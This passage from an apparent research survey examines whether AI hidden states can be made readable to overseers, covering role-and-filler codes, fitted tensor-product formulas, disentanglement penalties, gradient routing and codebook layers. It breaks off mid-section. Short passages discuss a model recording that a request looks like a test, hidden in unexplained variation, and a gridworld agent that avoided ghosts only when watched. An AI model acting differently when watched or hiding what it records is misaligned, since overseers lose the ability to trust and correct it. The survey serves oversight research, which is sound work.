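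An overseer would want to know which source determines Llama's answer when the two disagree. The obvious test is to insert a wrong answer, say 57 where Python computed 58, and see whether Llama writes 57. Another is to drop the original hidden state from the average. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report neither test. They did compare the even mix with an alternative based on normalisation, which usually scored slightly lower, but that comparison is little help in determining how much Llama relies on each source.

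Llama's output doesn't always seem to follow the inserted answer. On squaring followed by modulo, the system got only 58.9 percent right, far less than expected if the encoder misread 4 percent of questions. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suspect that a change at a single layer can't fully steer Llama on this task. The encoder may also have misread these questions more often than the 4 percent rate, which pools all the tasks. The thesis has clearer evidence from modulo questions, where the multi-token encoder read more than 99 percent of digits correctly but the final answer was right only 87 percent of the time. Misreading 1 percent of digits would affect only about 6 percent of questions, so in several percent Llama apparently received the right answer and wrote something else. However, the test was small, as the scores in the thesis look like fractions of a few dozen questions per task (3.1 and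 43.8 percent, for example, would be 1 and 14 out of 32).

### Tasks outside the rules

The similarity threshold is meant to stop the system from intervening in problems it has no program for. A question about 920 mod 895 scored 1.03 against the modulo code and below 0.07 against every other type. An integer division question was closest to modulo, but scored only 0.57, so the system did not intervene. Questions about history, ethics, art and other non-mathematical topics all scored below 0.8.

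Below the threshold, Llama runs as it would without the attachment. This protects its other abilities, but also means the code doesn't describe what the model does in these cases. The overseer learns only that the question matched none of eight kinds of arithmetic.

The threshold may not be as reliable as those examples suggest. The unmodified model answered every addition question correctly, and the system would have done the same if the threshold had blocked intervention on all of them, but it scored 98.2 percent. Dhanraj reports that the single-matrix encoder sometimes intervened wrongly when wording varied and training data was scarce. The multi-token encoder scored 66.7 percent on integer division, against 52.8 percent for Llama alone. He calls this generalisation, but the system had no program for division. Either it intervened on some of those questions or the two runs differed in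 another way.

The thesis also reports three other experiments with the code, which Dhanraj calls preliminary. One involves moving through a grid world, and another involves storing previous guesses in a number puzzle. In the third, separate vision models find and label the objects in a photograph, a program binds the labels and other properties into one vector, and a text-only language model uses queries to that vector to help answer simple questions, with 92 percent accuracy. Dhanraj did not compare this with models that process images directly. An overseer can read what the vector stores because the program wrote it, but the language model's own hidden states remain in whatever form training gave them.

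### Proposals for building the code in

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar proposes changing the transformer itself. Some attention heads would multiply role vectors by fillers from the residual stream, and others would approximate the inverse operation. A separate memory vector could accumulate bound pairs, such as the steps of a partial proof. Extra training losses would push role vectors towards being orthogonal and reward the network for recovering fillers from artificial bundles, including noisy ones.

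Dhayalkar also suggests three measures of "VSA-likeness". The first is how well a probe recovers each filler from its role after known role-filler pairs are inserted into a model. The second is how quickly recovery gets worse as more pairs are added. The third is how closely a simple VSA operation, such as convolution, can be fitted to what an attention head does. Good scores would show that a model's vectors behave like a VSA, but not that its answers depend on them. To test that, he proposes swapping the roles of two variables inside the model and checking whether its predictions change to match.

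His paper tests none of this. The binding heads have the most support from earlier work. The TP-Transformer already multiplied fillers by learned roles, though its gain over an ordinary transformer was small. The Dhanraj and Eliasmith encoder learned to produce bound pairs, but its training loss was never used to train the language model.

None of these projects trained a general language model wholly in a vector symbolic code. The TP-Transformer answers mathematics questions, the Hrrformer classifies long inputs, and the Llama project added a code to a model that was already trained. Dhayalkar does not settle how much of a model should follow the algebra, and he expects strict rules to limit what it can learn from ordinary text. His design keeps standard attention heads alongside the binding ones, and training determines how much the model relies on each.

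## Whether ordinary networks already use a role-and-filler code

The case for prescribing a role-and-filler code is weaker if ordinary training already produces one. An overseer could then fit the code to a finished network, so building it in would add less. Building it in should also reduce performance less, because the constraint would require roughly what the network does anyway. The TP-Transformer's small lead over an ordinary transformer would be consistent with ordinary transformers already using such a code.

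The most extensive evidence comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. One of the four researchers is Smolensky, who invented the tensor product scheme. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a trained network's hidden states with the formula

$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The sum is a tensor product representation of the input, and the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn it into a vector the same size as the hidden state. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains, and training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that best match the real hidden states. The trained formula computes a hidden state from the input without running the part of the network that normally produces it. To test the formula, McCoy and colleagues replace the real hidden state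 with the formula's output and count how often the rest of the network still gives a fully correct answer.

### Replacing hidden states with a formula

The first experiments used small networks of four architectures that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3 percent in the other. Giving every letter the same role worked badly. Defining each letter's role by its neighbours also worked badly, even though that scheme has 729 roles and the successful one has 21, so the good fit doesn't come just from having more vectors to adjust. But in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, a single shared role worked reasonably well.

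The larger test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the hidden states for the varying part of the prompt, at every token and in all 25 layers. In the best formula, each token's hidden state stores that token and all earlier ones, with roles such as "subject noun, as stored at the verb". Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

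That score counts correct answers rather than answers that match the original model's. GPT-OSS got 24 percent of the syllogisms wrong by itself, and the score does not measure whether the formula reproduces those mistakes, which an overseer would most want to understand.

### Editing one role or filler

The formula also predicts how to change part of a hidden state. To change the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this role" and added the one for "8 in this role". GPT-OSS should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 percent of the time. They also moved fillers to new roles. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98 percent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89 percent. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent.

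These interventions are evidence that the network uses the code, and they also indicate where it holds the information. The formula represents each word at its own token and at all later ones, so the full edit changes many hidden states. Editing only the word's own token worked almost as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. An overseer who looked only at that token might therefore find the word but miss its place in the structure.

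A role such as "object adjective" could stand only for a position in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues took pairs of sentences in which "popular" moves from fifth to eighth word but changes its grammatical role in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. For sentences like these, an edit worked at least 94 percent of the time on the structure it was computed for and at most 7 percent of the time on the other. For relative clauses, edits computed for the other structure worked up to 61 percent of the time, so word order still seems to play some part.

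### One formula behind several interpretability methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that a role-and-filler code explains why several existing methods work. If a hidden state is a sum of role-filler pairs, replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject should shift it by the same vector in every sentence. This would explain vector analogies, in which the difference between two hidden states carries over to another pair. A linear probe for the subject would be an unbinding operation, and a sparse autoencoder feature could detect one filler in one role.

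Zhang and McCoy tested this by fitting the formula once per network and deriving the other tools from it algebraically. They gave six-digit sequences to small recurrent networks, and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" to language models and sentence-embedding models. The table compares some of the derived tools with ones trained in the usual way. It shows accuracy for probes and, for autoencoders, how often a feature is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent. The autoencoders in this comparison were trained with labels.

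| Tool and network | Trained (%) | Derived from the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject probe, Qwen3-8B | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Subject probe, ModernBERT | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| First-digit probe, copying GRU | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| First-digit probe, reversing GRU | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Autoencoder features, GPT-OSS-20b | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Autoencoder features, Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 94.9 |

They also compared the formula with activation patching, an intervention that copies a hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of another. They constructed the replacement state by adding the formula's predicted difference between the two subjects to a real hidden state, rather than copying one from the other prompt. Across layers and tokens, the effects on the output correlated almost perfectly with those of ordinary patching (above 0.999 in three language models). This is good evidence that the formula gets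 the difference right, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the hidden state, which the method leaves in place.

### A good fit does not establish binding

A network could produce the same sums without binding fillers to roles. It might have one vector for "actor as subject" and an unrelated one for "actor as object". McCoy and colleagues built such a network, giving every letter-position pair its own random vector, and DISCOVER fitted it well. A good fit on familiar pairs therefore can't distinguish binding from a list of separate features.

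The formula has this freedom whenever its filler vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are fillers and its role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. Zhang and McCoy's sentence experiments meet that condition. They use 82 words with filler vectors of 128 or 256 coordinates, and three roles with role vectors of four coordinates. Most of their comparisons would therefore give much the same results if the network stored each pair separately, although they also report an exploratory test in which the formula generalised to unseen pairs. This problem affects the GPT-OSS formulas less, because their role vectors have 50 coordinates for between 185 and 3,771 roles.

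Unseen pairs provide a better test. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without, for example, any list that had C in third place, then tried it on lists that did. If pairs are unrelated vectors, the formula can match unseen fillers to their roles only by chance, and with $n$ of them it will be right at most $1/n!$ of the time. DISCOVER failed completely on the network with random pair vectors, as expected, but did clearly better than chance on nearly all the ordinary ones. The fit needed an extra penalty on using spare dimensions, which raised accuracy on unseen pairs in three of the language models from zero to between 86 and 90 percent.

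GPT-OSS's arithmetic was an exception. With two unseen pairs, the formula was right 43 percent of the time in the runs used to tune the penalty, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet editing a number in arithmetic worked 97.8 percent of the time. A successful edit shows that the network uses the information, but not that it stores the information through systematic binding.

### Reading the code back out

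DISCOVER maps the input to the hidden state, but an overseer needs the reverse mapping. That requires undoing $W$, which in Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks maps 4,096 numbers to 256 and so has no exact inverse. They use an approximate inverse, tuned on a sample of hidden states. It usually works, but the reversing GRU in the table is an exception. Given the formula's version of its hidden state, the network reverses 99.96 percent of sequences correctly, so that version must contain the first digit, but both kinds of linear probe recover the digit less than 60 percent of the time. A designer who prescribes a code can choose one that is easy to unbind.

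The Hyperdimensional Probe avoids the inversion by learning to translate hidden states into a vector symbolic code. Bronzini and colleagues trained it on analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso". The language model was given everything except the last word, and a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million weights learned to turn the model's hidden states into the bundle Denmark∗krone + Mexico∗peso. On new examples, using hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, the network's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct bundle, compared with about 0.5 when the hidden states were shuffled.

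Bronzini and colleagues then reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and unbound the resulting vectors. The probe's top answer was the missing word 83 percent of the time, averaged over six language models. The models themselves produced that word far less often, from 8 percent of the time for Llama 4 Scout to 48 percent for OLMo-2. Part of the gap comes from formatting, since Llama 4 often predicted a space first.

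Some of the answers the probe found may have come from the probe itself rather than the models. The reworded analogies use the same word pairs as the training examples, and the training target always includes the missing word. So the probe could have learned that Mexico goes with "peso" and supplied the answer after finding only "Mexico" and the idea of a currency in the hidden state. The test with shuffled hidden states doesn't rule this out. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure how well their safeguards separate what the probe decodes from what it has learned.

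The probe's failures are also hard to interpret. On mathematical analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found no concepts in about 90 percent of cases for the two models examined. Bronzini and colleagues describe these representations as blank. But Dhanraj and Eliasmith read the digits of arithmetic questions from Llama 3.1 with about 99 percent accuracy, so the probe may have missed numbers that were there.

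The second experiment used ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages instead of a fixed template. The probe's output had a similarity of only 0.53 to the correct code, compared with 0.24 when the hidden states were shuffled. The code was also simpler, a plain bundle of words such as "name", "ship" and "Napoleon" with no roles, so this experiment did not test whether the probe could read structure.

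### Signs of the code in GPT-2's weights

All of the evidence above comes from hidden states. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for the algebra in the weights of GPT-2 small. They tried to match each MLP neuron's input weights with a plain sum of token vectors. In a second round, they also allowed the outputs of attention heads and earlier neurons in the sum. In the first layer, more than 80 percent of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. One neuron's weights resembled a sum of first names, mostly male.

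The match was weaker in the middle layers, where only 30 to 50 percent of neurons reached even 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of a weight vector's squared length, and 0.5 for 25 percent, so most of each vector remains unexplained. The sums are evidence only of bundling. Knittel and colleagues interpret multiplication by GPT-2's weight matrices as binding and point out that the matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors, but random vectors of that length are nearly orthogonal too.

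### What the fitted formula misses, and what a built-in code could guarantee

In Zhang and McCoy's experiment, the formula accounted for 64 to 74 percent of the variation in the language models' hidden states at the full stop. Because the sentences differed only in subject, verb and object, the remaining variation depends on particular combinations of words, unless the fit was poor. A sum of separate pairs can't express those combinations. Anything the model computed by combining the words would probably be in that remainder.

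McCoy and colleagues found a related gap when they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct whole sentences from the hidden state at the full stop. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder was right 71 percent of the time with the real hidden states and 96 percent with the formula's versions of them. They conclude that the network contains a noisy copy of an exact symbolic code. An overseer who relies on the formula can therefore see the information as cleaner than it is in the network.

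The GPT-OSS replacements are the best evidence that the remainder doesn't matter, because accuracy barely fell without it. But a short program could solve any of the six tasks, and the researchers generated all the inputs from templates and wrote the parser that assigned the roles. In arithmetic, for instance, a number's role includes which operators came before it. For ordinary text, nobody has a parser that lists everything a model might represent, and McCoy and colleagues leave broader inputs to future work.

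A more basic limitation for oversight is that the formula predicts a hidden state from a person's description of the input. If the model also recorded that a request looked like a test, that information would be in the remainder, along with everything else the formula fails to capture. A large remainder is normal, so overseers couldn't treat one as a sign that the model had recorded something missing from the description.

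Building the code into the architecture could change this. If a layer could pass on only a sum of role-filler pairs from a fixed list, the overseer could read the pairs and subtract them from the layer's output. Any remainder would mean that the reading was wrong, even on inputs unlike any template. Like any architectural constraint, this would guarantee the form of the code but not the meaning of its labels.

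The effect of such a constraint on performance depends on what the remainder does. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some of it is useful, perhaps because it lets a network combine exact structure with the looser statistical patterns of natural language. If so, a strict code would reduce performance only slightly on arithmetic and syllogisms but more on ordinary text, where no one has yet tried replacing a model's hidden states in this way.

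## Penalties that separate factors, and the theorem that limits them

People have to define the roles in a role-and-filler code. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, had to write a parser that gave every word a role before they could fit their formula. Other researchers leave this work to training. They assume that a few independent *factors*, such as an object's position, size and colour, account for most of the variation in the data. They then add a penalty to the loss to encourage *disentanglement*, in which each factor has its own coordinate in the hidden state. If this worked, an overseer could read a factor from a single number, and nobody would have to label the data.

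### The β-VAE objective

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. They started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image $x$ into a short vector $z$ and then reconstructs the image from it. For each coordinate, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random draw, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. Training maximises

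$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of vectors that the encoder produces for image $x$. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term measures how far $q(z|x)$ is from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. For a single coordinate, this distance is

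$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

The distance is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If that holds for every image, the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information. To send information, the encoder has to move the mean or shrink the noise, and either change increases the distance. For example, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ give a distance of about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for the same distance.

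*Disentangling by Factorising*, which introduced a related method called FactorVAE, explains what the extra weight does. As *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows, the average of the second term over the data splits into two parts:

$$I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

$I(x;z)$ is the amount of information the vector carries about the image. The other part of the penalty compares the distribution of vectors over the whole data set, $q(z)$, with the reference distribution, whose coordinates are independent. Raising $\beta$ therefore penalizes dependence between coordinates more heavily, but it also penalizes information about the image, which makes reconstructions worse. FactorVAE leaves $\beta$ at 1 and adds a penalty on dependence alone.

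Independence doesn't explain why a coordinate should match a factor that people would recognise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that this happens because some factors matter more than others for reconstruction. If the decoder draws a shape a few pixels away from its true position, most of the match is lost, so position needs a precise coordinate. The encoder can set the noise separately for each coordinate but not for directions in between, so factors that need different precision fit best on different coordinates. To test the idea, they gave a simplified model the true factors and limited how much information it could encode. Below about 5 nats the model encoded only position. Its reconstructions also had the right scale at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

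This explanation doesn't cover factors that matter equally, such as horizontal and vertical position. Higgins and colleagues found those on separate coordinates too, an alignment they call very common but not guaranteed.

Their main test used 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares in every combination of position, scale and rotation. To score a model, they took pairs of images that shared one factor and used a linear classifier to identify that factor from the difference between the two vectors, averaged over the pairs. With $\beta = 4$ the score was 99.2 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for an ordinary VAE. But the images were blurrier, and the model sometimes lost factors that change only a few pixels. Higgins and colleagues also warn that independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled, since older statistical methods produce independent coordinates that generally don't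 match the factors.

### Why independence cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned that warning into a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new coordinate depends on every factor, while the new coordinates are still independent and have exactly the same distribution as the originals. A method that uses only the data therefore can't identify which coordinates are the original factors.

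The normal distribution gives the simplest example. Let $z_1$ be an object's size and $z_2$ its brightness, both independent standard normal variables, with 0 as the average. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each new coordinate has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$. Because the new coordinates are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they satisfy an independence penalty as well as the true ones do. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same images as the original decoder, with the same probabilities.

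Because $\hat z_1$ mixes size and brightness, an overseer who reads it as size will confuse an object of size 2 and average brightness with one of average size and brightness 2. Both objects have $\hat z_1 = 1.41$.

For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor into a normal variable, rotates, and converts back. The result is closely related to Elhage and colleagues' point that a network's coordinates can change completely while its outputs stay the same.

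The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make assumptions about both the model and the data. The β-VAE's assumption about the model is that noise is independent in each coordinate. This helps only if the true factors need different amounts of precision, which is an assumption about the data. An independence penalty in a large language model, such as the one used to train Steerling-8B, can't determine what the model's coordinates mean either.

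### How much the method matters

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the assumptions in existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The seed accounted for the rest, and its effect was often large enough for a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

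Locatello and colleagues found no measure that reliably identified the lucky runs without labels, and reconstruction error did not help. Good settings also transferred poorly. When they picked the setting with the best score on one set of images and used it on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59 percent of the time. When they also used a different score for the second set, that fell to 55 percent.

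Most of the penalties act on the noisy draws $z$, but researchers usually use the means $\mu$ as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the components of $z$ generally became less dependent on each other while the components of $\mu$ became more dependent, except in a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

The study used one network design for all the methods and fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. The images were also small and simple, but that makes the failure more worrying for anyone who hopes to separate the factors behind ordinary text. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score and not by another.

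### Using a few labels

Labels supply the information that the theorem shows is missing, since a mixture of size and brightness will not match a list of true sizes. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, asked how many labels are needed. They trained over 52,000 models on four of the image sets, with the true factors known for either 100 or 1,000 images. The 100 labeled images made up between 0.01 and 0.5 percent of a set, depending on its size.

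One way to use the labels is to train many models without them and keep the one that scores best on the labelled images. Another is to add a term to the loss that pushes the first coordinate towards the first factor, the second towards the second, and so on. Both approaches worked, but with 100 labelled images, adding the term gave the better result in 70.5 percent of comparisons. It kept its advantage when each label had a 10 percent chance of being random and when the labels gave only five rough levels. When the labels covered only two of the factors, both approaches did equally well with 100 images.

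Of the methods so far, only the added loss term ties a named factor to a chosen coordinate. Because it is still a penalty, the coordinate may also carry other information, and the factor may also appear elsewhere in the vector. Encouragingly, a stronger label term reduced the information that coordinates shared with factors other than their own. But these were artificial tasks with a complete list of factors, which nobody has for the text that a language model reads.

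Concept anchoring doesn't need a complete list of concepts. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose loss has three parts. One rewards reconstruction, another shapes the hidden states as a whole, and the third uses labels to put a few chosen concepts in known positions. Every hidden state has length 1, so a concept's position is a direction. Each concept needed labels on fewer than 0.1 percent of the samples.

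This is close to what an overseer would want for a short list of safety-relevant concepts, because the direction is known before training and the rest of the hidden state is left unconstrained. The unconstrained part could also hold a second copy of the concept, which erasing the chosen direction and probing again, as in the BERT experiments, would detect. A language model is also a much harder case than an autoencoder, because it has many layers that can rebuild the information.

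### Separate factors without separate slots

Giving each factor its own block of coordinates is the simplest case of Smolensky's tensor product. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) uses the general case. For a picture of a room, the roles are types of factor, such as floor colour and wall colour, and the fillers are values, such as magenta and orange. Each role is bound to its filler, and the sum of the bound pairs spreads every factor over all the coordinates. Sun and colleagues suspect that separate blocks make training harder, because an update to one factor gives little feedback to the others, and make each factor more vulnerable to noise.

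Exact tensor products are hard to learn because only isolated points in the space of possible vectors have the right form. In the *soft* version, a vector only has to be close enough to one of those points. Training uses pairs of images that differ in known factors. This is weaker information than labels because it can indicate that two rooms differ in floor colour without specifying either colour. Sun and colleagues report better disentanglement scores than methods with separate slots, faster training, and better results on later tasks with few examples.

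An overseer who knows the role vectors can unbind the floor colour as easily as reading a slot. The pairs of images give the roles their meaning, so the theorem doesn't apply, but someone still has to match the fillers to the names of colours. The softness also makes oversight harder. Subtracting the role-filler pairs from a soft tensor product can leave a remainder even when the reading is correct, and the definition limits only the remainder's size, not its contents.

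### Deciding which data may change which weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes how the network learns from the loss but leaves the loss itself largely unchanged. In ordinary training, backpropagation computes a gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask value of 0 stops an example from changing a part of the network, and a value of 1 allows the usual change. The network computes its outputs as usual, so the mask affects only what each part learns.

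In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Digits 0–4 could train only the top half of this code, and digits 5–9 only the bottom half. The training also penalised large values in the code and correlation between its halves. To check whether the bottom half still held information about digits 0–4, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits from that half alone. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel.

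| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With routing and penalties together, the bottom half contained almost nothing useful about digits 0–4. Without the penalties, the result depended on the main decoder. When each group of digits had its own decoder, the excluded digits could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the bottom half, although they had never been used to train it. The same was true of an encoder trained only on digits 5–9, presumably because digits share strokes, as 7 and 1 do. So a hidden state can contain information about something even when training included no examples of it. Cloud and colleagues call separating the digits this way "unnatural" and say that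 it takes heavy penalties. A similar split significantly reduced the accuracy of a classifier of everyday images.

They also used routing to give a meaning to one coordinate of a language model's residual stream. Wherever the next token was "California", a model with 303 million weights could learn only through coordinate 0 in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token whose output vector aligned most closely with that coordinate, and adding to the coordinate made the model write about California. But Oregon, Colorado and Texas also ranked high in alignment, though nobody had routed them. An overseer would know which coordinate to read, but its meaning would be broader than the label "California".

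Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption*. Once part of a network has learned a useful feature, that feature also helps to predict related text, so the rest of the network is under less training pressure to learn it. They suggest that routing many tokens to many neurons could in principle produce a network with a transparent code, but they suspect that simple attempts to do this with many concepts would lead to a high training loss.

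### Removing what a region has learned

Absorption is more useful for removing knowledge than for reading it, because developers can delete a region that has gathered a whole topic from incomplete labels. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after brief retraining on ordinary text. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, even with some retraining on two hazardous examples. Excluding the 20 tokens from the loss calculation made little difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

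A small experiment tested behaviour instead of knowledge, using an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the trainers could see whether it had reached a diamond or a ghost in only some of the games, and the agent could tell when they were watching. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when watched and to seek nearby ones when not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the two behaviours to separate modules and used only the diamond module. This did better than the alternatives even when the trainers could see just 1 percent of the squares.

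In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter for language models. They reserved a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for one topic. Examples labelled as on the topic could change only those weights, and the network processed examples labelled as unrelated with those weights switched off. Unlabelled examples trained the whole network as usual.

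Their measure of leakage compares the network, after deletion, with ordinary models trained on known amounts of the forbidden material. In one test, a model with 64 million weights was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7 percent of the unlabeled Spanish text, so leakage was 0.7 percent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

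Shilov and colleagues tested whether biology knowledge was really gone from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They retrained the model on biology and counted the steps until it did as well as a model trained on all the data. It needed 350 steps, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after ordinary training needed only 50. The separation was equivalent to losing about 5 percent of the training computation. The results on hidden copies are good, but the models were small and the researchers measured loss instead of performance on dangerous tasks.

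But they don't make the working model readable. Before deletion, the reserved weights write into the same residual stream as the other weights, and later layers can combine their output with anything else there. Routing controls which weights learn a topic, but not where information about it goes when the model runs. Cloud and colleagues propose treating strong activity in a reserved region as an alarm, but the alarm would also have to detect uses of the topic that bypass the region, and deletion tests measure those only indirectly.

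Developers have since scaled the method up, still mainly to make knowledge removable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives every MLP a small removable module for each sensitive topic, so that one model can give different users access to different knowledge. A setting lets a topic's examples also train the shared part of the network, which makes the model better at the topic but makes that knowledge harder to separate from the rest of the model. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in a production model.

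*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiments, on models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. The method freezes a trained model and routes new learning into small added modules, so it doesn't change where the model stores what it had already learned.

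## Hidden states built from a finite codebook

Gradient routing lets a hidden state take any values that lower the loss, whereas a *codebook* limits which values are possible. A codebook is a finite list of vectors, called codes, and a layer with a codebook can output only the sum of a few of them. An overseer can therefore record the layer's output exactly by listing those codes, such as "codes 12, 480 and 7,031". However, the network learns its codes during training, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for.

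Engineers have long compressed data by replacing each vector with the closest entry on a list, a technique called *vector quantization*. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) applied it at every layer of transformers. Their largest model had 410 million weights, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current language models.

### From an activation to a list of codes

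Let $a$ be the vector that part of a layer has just computed, and let the codebook contain $c_1, \dots, c_C$. The layer calculates the cosine similarity between $a$ and every code, finds the $k$ codes with the highest similarity, and replaces $a$ with their sum:

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen codes. Each chosen code has full weight, however close its match, so a code is either on or off. The network therefore can't carry extra information in a code's exact strength, as it could if strengths were continuous.

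Suppose the codebook has four codes, $k$ is 2 and the activation is (2, 1, 2). (Real codebook layers normalise the activation first.)

| Code | Coordinates | Cosine similarity with (2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | (1, 0, 1) | 0.94 |
| $c_2$ | (0, 1, 1) | 0.71 |
| $c_3$ | (1, −1, 0) | 0.24 |
| $c_4$ | (0, 0, −1) | −0.67 |

The layer selects $c_1$ and $c_2$ and passes on (1, 1, 2). It selects the same two codes for the activations (4, 2, 4) and (2, 0.5, 2), so later layers receive the same vector in all three cases.

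Tamkin and colleagues placed codebooks on the outputs of attention heads, MLPs, or both, before those outputs join the residual stream. With codebooks on both, a hidden state consists only of the token's starting vector plus contributions from known codes. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, the MLPs can still add anything to the stream, which gives the network a side channel. The two language models the researchers analysed most closely had codebooks only on the attention heads. Even in those models, information moves between tokens only through attention, so it has to pass through the codes.

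A small change in $a$ usually doesn't change which $k$ codes are chosen, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't update the earlier weights. The usual solution is the *straight-through estimator*, which calculates gradients as if the codebook had passed its input on unchanged. Among the codes, only the chosen ones receive gradients. A second loss term keeps them close to the activation they replace. Without this term, their length can grow, because cosine similarity ignores it.

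Tamkin and colleagues started from trained models and fine-tuned the whole network with the codebooks in place. When they froze the 24-layer language model and trained only its codes, it predicted 31 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 46 percent with full fine-tuning. The network therefore had to change to work with the codes, so the method prescribes a code rather than just reading an existing one.

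### How much a layer can still carry

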